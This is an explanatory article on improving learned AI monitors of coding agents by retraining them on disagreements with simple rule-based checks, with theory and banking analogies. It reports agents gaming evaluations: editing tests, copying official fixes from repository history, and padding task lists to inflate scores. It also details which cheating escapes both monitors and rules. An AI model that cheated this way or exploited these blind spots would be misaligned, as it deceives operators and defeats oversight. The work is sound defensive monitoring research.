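# Training learned AI monitors from disagreements with simple rule-based checks

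## The monitor, the rule and the retraining loop

An AI monitor is a program that reads what another AI system does and flags conduct its operators would want to know about. Some monitors are trained models, and others are fixed checks, a few lines long, that a programmer wrote by hand. Operators who run one of each will find that the two sometimes disagree. Cases that the hand-written check flags and the trained model passes look especially useful, and operators can retrain the model on them. Related methods in machine learning date from the 1990s. How much this improves a monitor depends on what the model can learn from these cases, and on how much misbehaviour never produces a disagreement.

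### Why developers monitor AI agents

The monitored systems are mostly *agents*, language models that act through tools. An agent runs commands, edits files and browses the web, often for many steps without a person approving each one. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines an AI system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. The primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

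UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed on cyber-security tasks sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the scoring software. When asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was of limited use.

So operators monitor agents from outside. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common practice of combining ordinary security and network monitoring with a language model that reviews the agent's tool calls, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") or both. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors have become the main form of oversight for agents that AI companies use internally, and companies often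 build these monitors from their own models. Some run several kinds of monitor at once, as in the layered system OpenAI describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### What a learned monitor reads and returns

A user might give a coding agent a code repository, a bug report and a set of failing tests, and the agent works until the tests pass. It can make them pass by fixing the bug or by changing the tests. A *session* is one complete run, from the request to the agent's last action, and a bad session is one that contains real misbehaviour.

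A learned monitor receives the session as text and returns a judgement. Its designer chooses how much text to give it. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested three inputs: the task and the agent's final report; those two plus the full log of actions and results; and all of that plus a mechanically generated list of what each action had changed. The monitor returned a suspicion score between 0 and 1, a category, the identifiers of the suspicious events and an explanation. A threshold of 0.5 determined whether the session was flagged or passed.

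Operators can make such a monitor by writing instructions for an existing model, as Kezendirane did, or by training one. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes monitors that Sinha and colleagues trained on 8,688 transcripts, half of them benign. A teacher model read each transcript together with a written specification of scheming (roughly, an AI covertly working against its overseers) and wrote a rationale that ended in a score from 0 to 10. The monitors learned to reproduce the rationale and the score. They read only the visible transcript, because private reasoning may become unreliable evidence in future models. A monitor trained this way has already learned its teacher's judgement, both good and bad, before any rule is used to check it.

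### What a rule does

The rule in this example flags a session if any action changes a test file. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, and anyone can read it to see what it covers. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) used a strict match of this kind in *Hodoscope* to pick out clear-cut cheating in one of their test sets, and warned that such a rigid pattern may miss misbehaviour earlier in the list of actions.

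Whether a rule can identify a dangerous action depends on whether the danger is visible in the action's text. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) separates two kinds of dangerous action. "Lexical" dangers contain a fixed string, such as the command that deletes a whole filesystem, which a pattern match can detect. "Semantic" dangers look the same as harmless actions. For example, an engineer debugging a server and a thief may type the identical command to read a stored password. Yang wrote an extra pack of rules for cloud systems and tested it on cases held back from development. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change in the three categories that depended on intent.

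Rules therefore tend to miss whole categories rather than scattered cases. The rule engine in *trajectory-judge* (2026) caught every planted fault of four types and none of two others. A rule the researchers wrote afterwards caught all 50 faults in which the agent had used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's checker had passed, so closing a gap can add many false alarms. *Cadence* (2026) found a similar gap for ordinary failures, as opposed to misconduct. A monitor that matched sequences of actions against predefined rules never fired in 35 of the 152 tasks that a coding agent failed. Those failures mostly came from bad reasoning about the code, which left no pattern to match.

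### One round of the loop

Both checks run on every session. The operators then collect the sessions that the rule flagged but the monitor passed into a *disagreement set*. They leave out sessions that the monitor flagged but the rule passed.

A flag from the rule doesn't prove misbehaviour. The user may have asked the agent to update the tests, in which case the monitor was right to let the session through. *Adjudication* is the review that settles whether the flag was correct, done by a person or by a process stronger than the monitor. Companies already have staff who do similar work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes human reviewers who examine what monitors flag and judge whether it is concerning. Because human review is slow, operators may adjudicate only a sample, or skip the step and treat the rule's flag as the correct answer. Skipping it to save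 money is a major choice, because the monitor then trains on the rule's flags instead of a reviewer's judgements of the cases the rule selected.

Next the operators change the monitor. They can *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training with the new cases and their labels, or leave the model alone and revise its prompt by adding an instruction or a few worked examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a procedure much like the second method: run a model judge over a set of items, compare its scores with human ones, study the mismatches, change the prompt, and repeat. The human scores there come from experts, and they are a much better source of corrections than a check for edited files.

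Revising a prompt can also trade one kind of error for another without removing many. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes two additions to the prompt of a detector of malicious "skills" (add-on packages of instructions and code that an agent can load), each aimed at causes of error found in earlier failures. False alarms fell in every setting, but misses rose in some. Kezendirane saw a starker trade-off with a small monitor of eight billion parameters. Under one prompt, it caught 13 of 14 attempted cheats but also flagged 20 of 35 sessions in which the agent had merely failed. Under another, it flagged none of those failed sessions but caught only four cheats.

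Finally the operators deploy the new version, leave the rule as it was, and the next batch of sessions comes in.

### Measuring the two checks

Four measures describe how well a check works. *Recall* is the share of bad sessions that the check flags. A *miss* is a bad session that it passes, so the miss rate is one minus recall. A *false alarm* is a benign session that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign sessions that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are bad. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored monitors by miss rate and false alarm rate, and found that most did better on one at the expense of the other.

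As a running example, suppose an operator has 100,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are bad. The monitor catches 800 of the bad sessions and flags 2% of the 99,000 benign ones. The rule catches 300 of the bad sessions and flags 1% of the benign ones.

| | Monitor | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions caught | 800 | 300 |
| Bad sessions missed | 200 | 700 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 990 |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |
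| Precision | 28.8% | 23.3% |

The precision is low because bad sessions are rare, so 2% of the benign sessions is more than 80% of the bad ones. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and benign sessions, such as AutoMonitor-Bench, the same monitor would have a precision of about 98%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem in a deployed AI service for schools. Once real failures had become rare, false alarms far outnumbered them, even at a false alarm rate as low as 1%.

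### Four outcomes for a bad session

For any bad session there are four possibilities. Both checks catch it, only the monitor does, only the rule does, or neither does. The totals above do not say how many sessions fall into each group, since that depends on how the two sets of errors overlap. If the rule is no likelier to catch a bad session that the monitor missed than one that the monitor caught, the 1,000 bad sessions divide like this:

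| | Rule flags | Rule passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Monitor passes | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The monitor misses 200 bad sessions. The rule catches 60 of them, which enter the disagreement set and can be used for retraining. The other 140 are *shared misses*, which produce no flag and therefore no disagreement or training case. Other overlaps are possible with the same totals. If the rule caught only bad sessions that the monitor also caught, the disagreement set would hold no bad sessions and all 200 would be shared misses. If the rule caught all 200 of the monitor's misses, there would be no shared misses. An operator cannot tell which overlap is the real one, because the operator does not know that there are 1,000 bad sessions in total. Reviewing every flag from both checks would turn up 860 bad sessions, and the operator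 might reasonably assume that there were no others.

Kezendirane's experiment fills in some of these cells with real sessions. The agent had to reconcile orders with delivery records, and in 14 of 60 sessions it tried one of two known tricks for inflating its score. A two-rule check flagged all 14. The strongest monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged nine in its main configuration. That puts five sessions in the "rule only" cell and none in the "neither" cell. Those five would be ideal for retraining, but the rules encode the same two definitions that Kezendirane used to label the sessions, so they were almost certain to catch every case. In scripted sessions, the agent used a third trick that neither rule covers. It padded its list with extra orders and completed those, which raised the completed fraction. Gemini usually described the padding correctly but flagged none of the first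 five such sessions and none of 25 new ones. All 30 belong in the "neither" cell, so retraining on disagreements with those two rules would never have included them, however many rounds were run.

Both an AI model and a simple rule can miss cheating by a coding agent. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, some agents ran a command that lists a repository's past and future changes, found the official fix there and copied it. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they gave it the report that described the exploit. A rule against editing test files would also miss the exploit, because the agent didn't edit any.

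It is also doubtful whether the 60 sessions in the "rule only" cell justify retraining, because the rule has already flagged them. An operator who treats a flag from either check as an alert, the *either-flag baseline*, catches all 60 without retraining. The loop is worthwhile only if the monitor learns something from these sessions that applies to sessions the rule does not flag. It could learn that tampering with the standard of success is suspect in any form, and begin to catch agents that write code to recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. Or it could learn only that edits to test files are suspect, which would duplicate the rule using more compute and repeat its false alarms on users who wanted their tests updated. Evaluating the loop therefore means asking what the monitor learns from the rule, and also which blind spots persist from round to round because neither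 check ever flags them.

No published study appears to run exactly this loop on an AI monitor, but the closest ones each change one part of it. Yang's system reverses the direction, so that a model judge writes new rules for lexical threats and stores past verdicts as guidance for semantic ones. Storing the judge's verdicts unchecked raised accuracy on the semantic cases by only two percentage points, while storing only those that a second judge corroborated raised it from 70% to 84%, which supports adjudication. Zhong and colleagues had people use software that highlights unusual behaviour to find cheating, then added descriptions of the cheating to model judges' prompts. The weaker judges improved by up to 6.5 points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a judge scores bad cases above benign ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small monitor on 153,581 examples of known kinds of misbehaviour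 and benign conduct, and it improved mostly on kinds similar to those in its training data.

The rest of the evidence is less direct. Two bodies of theory bear on what a monitor can learn from disagreements. In *co-training*, two classifiers use different evidence, and each provides training labels for the other. In *active learning*, disagreement is used to choose which cases to label. On shared misses, some studies measure how often independently written programs, language models and graders fail on the same inputs. Other tests apply rules and model judges to the same material, such as the EvilGenie benchmark of cheating by coding agents.

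## What the disagreement set contains

The disagreement set holds the 60 bad sessions that only the rule catches, together with a much larger number of benign ones. The rule flags 990 benign sessions. If the two checks err independently on benign sessions as well as on bad ones, the monitor passes 98% of those 990, or about 970. The set therefore contains about 1,030 sessions, of which roughly 6% are bad. The whole batch divides like this:

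| | Bad | Benign | Total | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 240 | 20 | 260 | 92% |
| Only the monitor flags | 560 | 1,960 | 2,520 | 22% |
| Only the rule flags (disagreement set) | 60 | 970 | 1,030 | 6% |
| Neither flags | 140 | 96,050 | 96,190 | 0.1% |

Over all its flags the rule has a precision of 23%, so 6% may look surprisingly low. But the monitor has already read these sessions and passed them, and it passes 98% of benign sessions and only 20% of bad ones. Its pass cuts the odds of misbehaviour to about a fifth, from 300 bad against 990 benign to 60 against 970. In general, the ratio of bad to benign sessions in the set is

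When the rule flags a session and the monitor passes it, either the monitor has missed a bad session or the rule has raised a false alarm. If the rule's and the monitor's errors are independent among bad sessions and among benign ones, the expected ratio of missed bad sessions to false alarms in this set is (bad sessions × rule's recall × monitor's miss rate) ÷ (benign sessions × rule's false alarm rate × share of benign sessions the monitor passes).

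With the figures above, the ratio of bad to benign sessions is (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (99,000 × 0.01 × 0.98), or 60 to 970. The ratio depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. If only 100 of the 100,000 sessions were bad, the set would hold six bad sessions and 979 benign ones. It is also generous to assume that the two checks miss bad sessions independently, because fewer than 60 reach the set if the checks tend to miss the same ones.

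Figures from money-laundering detection suggest that real disagreement sets can contain a far smaller share of true cases. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares a simple rule with a learned model on 1.43 million synthetic transactions. The rule, which flagged very large payments and certain cross-border ones, raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 cases of laundering. The model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, and missed 1,633 cases. These totals imply that the rule alone caught between 461 and 525 cases, so about one disagreement in 300 was a real case. At least 1,108 of the 1,697 laundering transactions were missed by both.

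### Training on the rule's flags without review

If the operator skips adjudication and labels all 1,030 sessions as bad, about 94% of the labels will be wrong. Models can often tolerate a lot of *label noise*, or wrong labels in training data, when the errors are random. These errors are systematic, because every mislabeled session is a benign one in which the agent edited a test file. Such an edit is the one thing all 1,030 sessions share, so the easiest thing for the monitor to learn is to flag edits to test files.

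If training taught the monitor exactly this lesson and changed nothing else about it, the monitor would catch 860 bad sessions in the next similar batch and raise 2,950 false alarms. The either-flag baseline gives the same results without a training run.

Training on 970 ordinary engineering sessions labelled as misconduct could also have a worse result, because the monitor might generalize from them and flag ordinary engineering more often. Neither check flags 96,050 of the benign sessions, so each additional 1% of these that the monitor flagged would add about 960 false alarms.

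### Training on reviewed cases

A reviewer who judged all 1,030 sessions correctly would label 60 as positives and 970 as *hard negatives*, benign examples that closely resemble bad ones. An edit to a test file no longer predicts the label, because sessions in both groups contain one. To fit these labels, the monitor must use other evidence, such as whether the user asked for the change or whether the edited test still checks anything.

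The table below compares the possible results on a new batch like the old one, assuming the monitor's verdicts on all other sessions stay the same.

| | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor alone | 800 | 1,980 | 28.8% |
| Either-flag baseline, no retraining | 860 | 2,950 | 22.6% |
| Monitor that has learned to copy the rule | 860 | 2,950 | 22.6% |
| Monitor that has learned the reviewer's distinction | 860 | 1,980 | 30.3% |

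Even the monitor in the last row detects nothing that the either-flag baseline misses. If the operator stops treating the rule's flags as alerts, though, it removes 970 false alarms, a third of the baseline's total, which may well justify the work. To detect more, the monitor must generalise to some of the 140 shared misses without losing sessions it used to catch. Memorising the 1,030 old sessions would not help it on new ones. If it caught a quarter of the shared misses, the total detected would rise from 860 to 895.

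Banks already use learned models to filter the alerts that rules raise. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) proposes a "triage model" that scores each alert from a bank's rules, so the bank can drop low-scoring alerts or review high-scoring ones first. Because the model scores only those alerts, it can save investigators time but cannot find cases that the rules did not flag.

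Review has to be very accurate to produce clean labels from such a diluted set. A reviewer who judges 95% of both bad and benign sessions correctly would confirm 57 of the 60 bad sessions, but would also call about 49 of the 970 benign ones bad. Nearly half the positive examples would still be wrong. *AMLgentex* (2025) describes errors in both directions in banks' own labels. A transaction that a bank has reported to the authorities is not always a confirmed case of laundering, and an investigator may wrongly close a real case.

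Seventeen reviews for each bad session is inefficient if the operator does them only to obtain training data. But an operator who runs the either-flag baseline already reviews these sessions as alerts, so getting the labels takes little extra work.

### Labels exist only where something flagged

If reviewers adjudicated every flag from either check, they would label 3,810 sessions and leave 96,190 unlabeled, including 140 bad ones. Operators commonly treat unflagged cases as benign in training. Here, that would mislabel those 140 sessions, which are only 0.15% of the unlabeled sessions but 14% of all the bad ones. Each wrong label would train the monitor to keep passing a bad session.

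Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this difficulty in bail decisions and other settings in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone can observe, and the released defendants are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

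One way around the problem is to compare lenient and strict decision-makers. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Cases there are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and asked what would happen if an algorithm jailed the riskiest of them. The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher, which cut failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of additional defendants in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have cut them by 32.9%. The comparison doesn't require guessing the outcomes of people whom every judge would have jailed, because the algorithm only jails people whom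 a lenient judge released.

A fixed rule provides no such variation, because it gives the same answer on the same session every time. An operator could create some variation by lowering the monitor's alert threshold on a random share of sessions. That would produce labels for sessions just below the usual threshold, but not for those the monitor scores as entirely routine.

Jensen and Iosifidis (2022), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, set out when a model trained only on flagged cases can correctly judge unflagged ones. Let *x* be everything the model reads about a case, let *y* = 1 if the case is bad, and let *s* = 1 if the old system flagged it. They assume that *s* and *y* are conditionally independent given *x*, so that among cases that look identical to the model, a flag adds no information about which are bad. Then

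P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *s* = 1),

and what the model learns from flagged cases holds for all cases with the same *x*. They also assume that P(*s* = 1 | *x*) > 0 wherever P(*y* = 1 | *x*) > 0. In words, every kind of case that might be bad must have some chance of a flag.

The rule about test files automatically satisfies the independence assumption if the monitor reads the whole session, because the session determines whether the rule fires. But it completely fails the other requirement, because this rule can never flag an agent that cheats without editing a test file. The disagreement set therefore has no labelled examples of such cheating, and the monitor can judge these sessions only by extrapolating from the labelled ones or by using what it had already learned.

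This failure is usual under selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the requirement is rarely reasonable, because the cases people find easiest to place in the unlabelled group never enter the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates only under similar assumptions. If the person selecting cases saw information missing from the records, the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

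*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates a child-abuse hotline where staff decide which calls to investigate. The researchers hid the outcomes of all the calls that staff had screened out, then scored each model on every call. Hiding the outcomes lowered performance for every method except a model trained to predict the staff's own decisions, which the records contained for every call. Similarly, a monitor's training data has the rule's verdict for all 100,000 sessions but the truth for only a few thousand, so the rule is much easier to learn than the truth.

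### Evidence from banks

Anti-money-laundering work is the closest large-scale parallel to the loop. Fixed rules flag transactions, bank officers dismiss each alarm or report it to the authorities, and researchers train models on the outcomes. Jensen and Iosifidis put the share of false alarms as high as 98%. They describe a data set of 6,113 alarms from one American institution, of which officers reported 34.

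In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) tested which of these cases are needed to train a model. They used transactions from DNB, Norway's largest bank, between April 2014 and December 2016. Some had led to a report, some had set off an alert that officers dismissed, and the rest were a random selection that no rule had flagged. The researchers trained one model on all three kinds, one without the dismissed alerts and one without the unflagged transactions, using 13,782 examples for each. They tested the models on the last six months of the data, which included 147 reported transactions.

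| Training data | AUC, all test transactions | AUC, flagged transactions only | Share to check to find 95% of reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Without dismissed alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Without unflagged transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

The alerts that officers dismissed correspond to the 970 hard negatives. When the model was trained without dismissed alerts, it gave them high scores and ranked flagged transactions much worse. This is good evidence for keeping benign disagreements in the training data, correctly labelled, instead of training only on confirmed misbehaviour.

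When tested only on flagged transactions, the model trained without unflagged ones seemed almost as good as the model trained on everything. It did worse when the test included ordinary transactions, where the bank would have had to check 45% of transactions instead of 32% to find the same share of reported cases. A monitor retrained only on rule-flagged sessions could have the same weakness, and an operator who tested it on more rule-flagged sessions would probably not notice.

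Jullum and colleagues estimate that their full model would let the bank find 95% of the reported cases with 36% fewer checks than its existing process. This would substantially reduce false alarms, but it doesn't show that the model finds laundering the rules miss, because every positive example, in training and in the test, began as an alert from the rules. The researchers treated the unflagged transactions as legitimate although nobody had investigated them, so they would have counted any real laundering the model found there as a false alarm.

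Later data sets have the same gap. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) built the one in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* from 20,000 alerts at the Danish bank Spar Nord. They acknowledge that it leaves out clients who never set off an alert, but argue that the alternative is a set of clients without labels.

A simulation can measure the gap between confirmed labels and actual crimes, because its designer knows which payments are criminal. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) simulated about 1.56 million payments, 2,995 of them criminal. A criminal payment received a confirmed label only if a simulated rule system flagged it and a simulated investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received one, and the other 2,560 or so were recorded as legitimate. Evasive schemes, which used delays, new accounts and amounts below the reporting thresholds, received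 labels about half as often as standard ones. In the test period, the best model found 40 of the 44 confirmed cases, a recall of 91%, but the rules had already caught all 44. A monitor evaluated only on confirmed rule flags could likewise score well while missing cases that the rules also miss.

### Disagreements in the other direction

The loop leaves out the 2,520 sessions that the monitor flagged and the rule passed. This is the right choice without adjudication. The rule misses 70% of bad sessions, so a pass from the rule is weak evidence that a session is benign. If the operator labelled all these sessions benign, 560 bad sessions would be mislabelled in the training data, and the monitor would learn to pass most of the misbehaviour it now catches.

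With adjudication, leaving these sessions out is wasteful. About one in 4.5 is bad, compared with one in 17 in the disagreement set, and reviewers probably examine them already because the monitor raised an alert. They also contain 1,960 of the monitor's 1,980 false alarms, so training only on sessions the monitor passed would do almost nothing to reduce its over-flagging.

The 2,520 sessions also supply variety that the disagreement set lacks. None of them includes an edit to a test file, whereas every session in the disagreement set does, because the rule detects those edits. The 560 bad sessions among the 2,520 are therefore the only confirmed examples of other kinds of misbehaviour, and training on them could help the monitor keep catching such cases while it learns from the rule.

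Rules can miss most of the cases that people report, as they did at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Paoletti, Giobergia and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, report that the bank's rules raised about 18,000 alarms in six months, of which 58 became relevant reports on cash activity. Branch managers, who had much more information, filed 7,164 such reports. The researchers built a system that ranks accounts by how unusual their cash activity is. It learns without labels, so what the rules flagged in the past does not limit what it can find. With about as many alerts as the rules had raised for this kind of activity, it identified more than 200 of the branches' cases but missed 26 of the rules' 58.

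Bank experts then examined the 50 accounts that each of two models ranked as most unusual among those that neither the rules nor the branches had reported. They judged 13 from one model and 15 from the other worth further inspection. This is a much weaker standard than proven laundering, since in the bank's experience only about 5.7% of cases that look interesting at this stage end in a report that the authorities keep open. Early results after deployment were also encouraging, with first-level reviewers escalating 36 of the 68 model detections they had processed (53%), compared with 13% of detections from the rules.

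The experts rejected the other 72 accounts. These were unusual, but the reasons were things like large wedding gifts or probable payments for undeclared work. Labelled examples like these could teach a model which oddities to ignore, and a loop that collected only the rules' alerts would have missed them.

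## When a rule can teach a monitor more than the rule knows

Training on unreviewed flags worked badly with the rule about test files because all the wrong labels were on one kind of session. If the wrong labels were spread randomly across the benign sessions, a monitor trained on them could learn to catch misbehaviour that the rule misses, even if nobody reviewed the flags. The theory behind this comes from *co-training*, a way of training two classifiers that read different evidence about the same cases.

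### Two views of a web page

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to classify university web pages when very few had labels. They use two kinds of evidence about each page, which they call *views*. One is the words on the page, and the other is the words in links that point to it from other pages. They assume that either view would be enough to classify every page correctly, given enough labelled examples. A classifier that reads only links might learn that "my advisor" usually points to a faculty member's home page. It can then label the pages behind such links, and those labels can train a classifier that reads only page text. The text classifier can label pages for the link classifier in the same way.

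They used the method to find course home pages, which made up 22% of a set of 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. Both classifiers started from the same 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier chose the page it rated most likely to be a course home page and the three it rated least likely, labelled them accordingly, and added them to the training set. Compared with training on the 12 pages alone, co-training cut the text classifier's error rate from 12.9% to 6.2%, and the combined classifiers' error rate from 11.1% to 5.0%. The link classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words.

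In the monitoring loop, labels go only from the rule to the monitor. Blum and Mitchell's main theorem is about this simpler, one-way arrangement, in which a weak classifier on one view of the data supplies labels for a learner on the other.

### What the theorem requires

The weak classifier must be what Blum and Mitchell call a *weakly useful predictor*. For some ε that is not vanishingly small, it must fire on at least a share ε of all cases, and the share of bad cases among those it fires on must exceed the overall share by at least ε. This is a weak requirement, and the rule in the running example meets it. The rule fires on 1.29% of sessions, and 23.3% of those are bad, compared with 1% of all sessions.

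The requirement that is hard to meet is *conditional independence given the label*. Among bad sessions, and separately among benign ones, the evidence the rule reads must give no information about the evidence the monitor reads. The test-file rule cannot meet this condition if the monitor reads the whole transcript, because the transcript contains the edits. Suppose instead the rule reads network logs and flags a session if the agent's machine contacted an address outside an approved list, while the monitor reads the transcript but not the logs. Assume this rule has the same recall and false alarm rate as before.

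The theorem also requires that the right classifier for the monitor's view be learnable under *random classification noise*, meaning that some efficient algorithm can find a nearly correct classifier from examples whose labels have each been flipped at random with the same probability, below one half. If all these conditions hold, the weak predictor and enough unlabelled cases can train a classifier to any desired accuracy. Fine-tuning a language model carries no such guarantee, so for real monitors the theorem describes what is possible in principle.

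The proof treats the rule's verdict as a noisy label for the transcript. The rule mislabels 70% of bad sessions by passing them and 1% of benign sessions by flagging them. Independence makes these errors random with respect to the monitor's input. The standard definition of learnability assumes that both classes have the same error rate, below 50%, but Blum and Mitchell show that the two rates only have to sum to less than 100%. The learner can balance them by changing some "benign" labels to "bad" at random. Here, changing about 41% of the "benign" labels would give both classes an error rate of about 41%, which is below the 50% limit.

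If the rule fires on a share *b* of bad sessions and a share *a* of benign ones, its two error rates are 1 − *b* and *a*, which sum to less than 1 whenever *b* is greater than *a*. Any rule that fires on a larger share of bad sessions than of benign ones can therefore supply usable labels, although the learner needs more data as the gap shrinks.

### Why noisy flags can rank sessions correctly

A short calculation shows how a model can exceed the rule that labelled its training data. Let *x* be everything the monitor reads about a session. The rule can fire because the session is bad and the rule caught it, or because the session is benign and the rule raised a false alarm, so

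P(rule fires | *x*) = P(fires | bad, *x*) × P(bad | *x*) + P(fires | benign, *x*) × P(benign | *x*).

By independence, *x* has no effect on the firing rate once the label is fixed. The rate is *b* for every bad session and *a* for every benign one, and since P(benign | *x*) = 1 − P(bad | *x*), this gives

P(rule fires | *x*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × P(bad | *x*).

With *b* = 0.30 and *a* = 0.01, the chance of a flag is 0.01 + 0.29 × P(bad | *x*).

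| Chance that the session is bad, given the transcript | Chance that the log rule fires |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 27.1% |
| 100% | 30.0% |

The right-hand column rises with the left, so a model that accurately predicts the rule's flags also ranks sessions by how likely they are to be bad. The model sees only the transcript, which helps it predict the rule's verdict only through what it reveals about misbehaviour. The rule's misses don't distort the ranking, because the transcripts of the 300 bad sessions it caught are a random sample of those from all 1,000 bad sessions.

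This can let the retrained monitor catch bad sessions that both checks missed. Suppose that 400 of the sessions the monitor passed share a feature it has not learned to treat as suspicious, such as a sudden report of success after a long run of failures, and that 100 of them are bad. The log rule will flag about 30 of the bad sessions and three of the benign ones, or 8.3% of the group, compared with about 1% of the other sessions the monitor passed. A model trained to predict flags will give the whole group higher scores, including the 70 bad sessions that neither check flagged. If the retrained monitor flagged all 400 while the operator kept the log rule running, the two checks would together catch 930 bad sessions, 70 more than the either-flag baseline. They would also raise about 300 more false alarms, so roughly one in five of the additional alerts would be correct.

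For this calculation, the disagreement set is useless on its own, because the rule flagged every session in it and a model cannot learn what predicts a flag without seeing unflagged sessions. The operator must add the 96,190 sessions that neither check flagged, or a random sample of them, as a comparison group. The formula still holds if the operator leaves out the sessions that the monitor flagged, because the monitor's verdict depends only on *x*.

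### Setting the threshold

A model trained this way never predicts above 30%, even for sessions that are certainly bad, so an operator who used a 50% threshold would flag nothing. To flag sessions that are more likely bad than benign, the operator would have to set the threshold at 15.5%, but that figure depends on *a* and *b*, which the operator doesn't know.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove the general version of this point. When label noise is random and its total is not too high, the best ranking learned from noisy labels is the same as the best ranking learned from clean ones, though each threshold on the noisy-label scores corresponds to a different threshold on the clean-label scores. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) also shows that a learner can optimise AUC without knowing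 the noise rates.

If some transcripts are unmistakably benign and others unmistakably bad, the operator can estimate the rates from the model's own predictions, because by the formula the lowest predicted chance of a flag is *a* and the highest is *b*. Blanchard and colleagues tested such an estimator, using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the predictions instead of the extremes to limit the effect of outliers. With only 1% of sessions bad, the 99th percentile may still fall on a benign session, so reviewing a few hundred sessions at different scores would be a safer way to choose a threshold.

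Blanchard and colleagues also relax Blum and Mitchell's assumption that each view is enough to determine the label. This matters for monitoring because a log of network addresses is not enough to determine whether an agent misbehaved. *The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training*, a machine learning blog post, argues more generally that co-training depends on the views being independent and does not need each view to be sufficient. However, independence is much harder to obtain.

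### How the firing rates can vary

The formula assumes one firing rate for all bad sessions and one for all benign sessions, but both rates are likely to vary with what the transcript contains. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), which covers learning from a few labelled positives and many unlabelled cases, points out that the labelled positives may be those that are easier to obtain or more obvious.

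This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the rule fires on 50% of blatant misbehaviour, 5% of subtle misbehaviour and 1% of benign sessions. A transcript with a 90% chance of being subtle misbehaviour, and otherwise benign, has a 4.6% chance of being flagged, while one with a 20% chance of being blatant misbehaviour, and otherwise benign, has a 10.8% chance. A model that predicted flags perfectly would rank the second transcript higher, although it is less likely to contain misbehaviour. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that learning to rank from noisy labels still works for a broad class of noise that varies from case to case, but no such result can apply when the noise reverses the order, as it does here.

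The rule's false alarm rate can also vary between types of session. For example, a user may ask an agent to install software, which requires contacting outside addresses, and this request appears in the transcript. If the rule fires on 10% of benign sessions of this type, the monitor would learn to give a benign installation the same score as an ordinary session with a 31% chance of being bad.

The most serious problem is that "bad" covers several kinds of conduct. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 bad sessions leak data and 600 tamper with tests, and the log rule catches 294 of the leaks and six of the tampering sessions. Its recall is still 30%, but it flags 73.5% of the leaks and only 1% of the tampering sessions, the same rate as for benign sessions. A model trained on its flags would learn to recognise leaks, including many of the 106 that the rule misses, but would get no signal about tampering.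 It could even get worse at detecting tampering, because 594 of the 600 tampering sessions would appear in the training data as unflagged.

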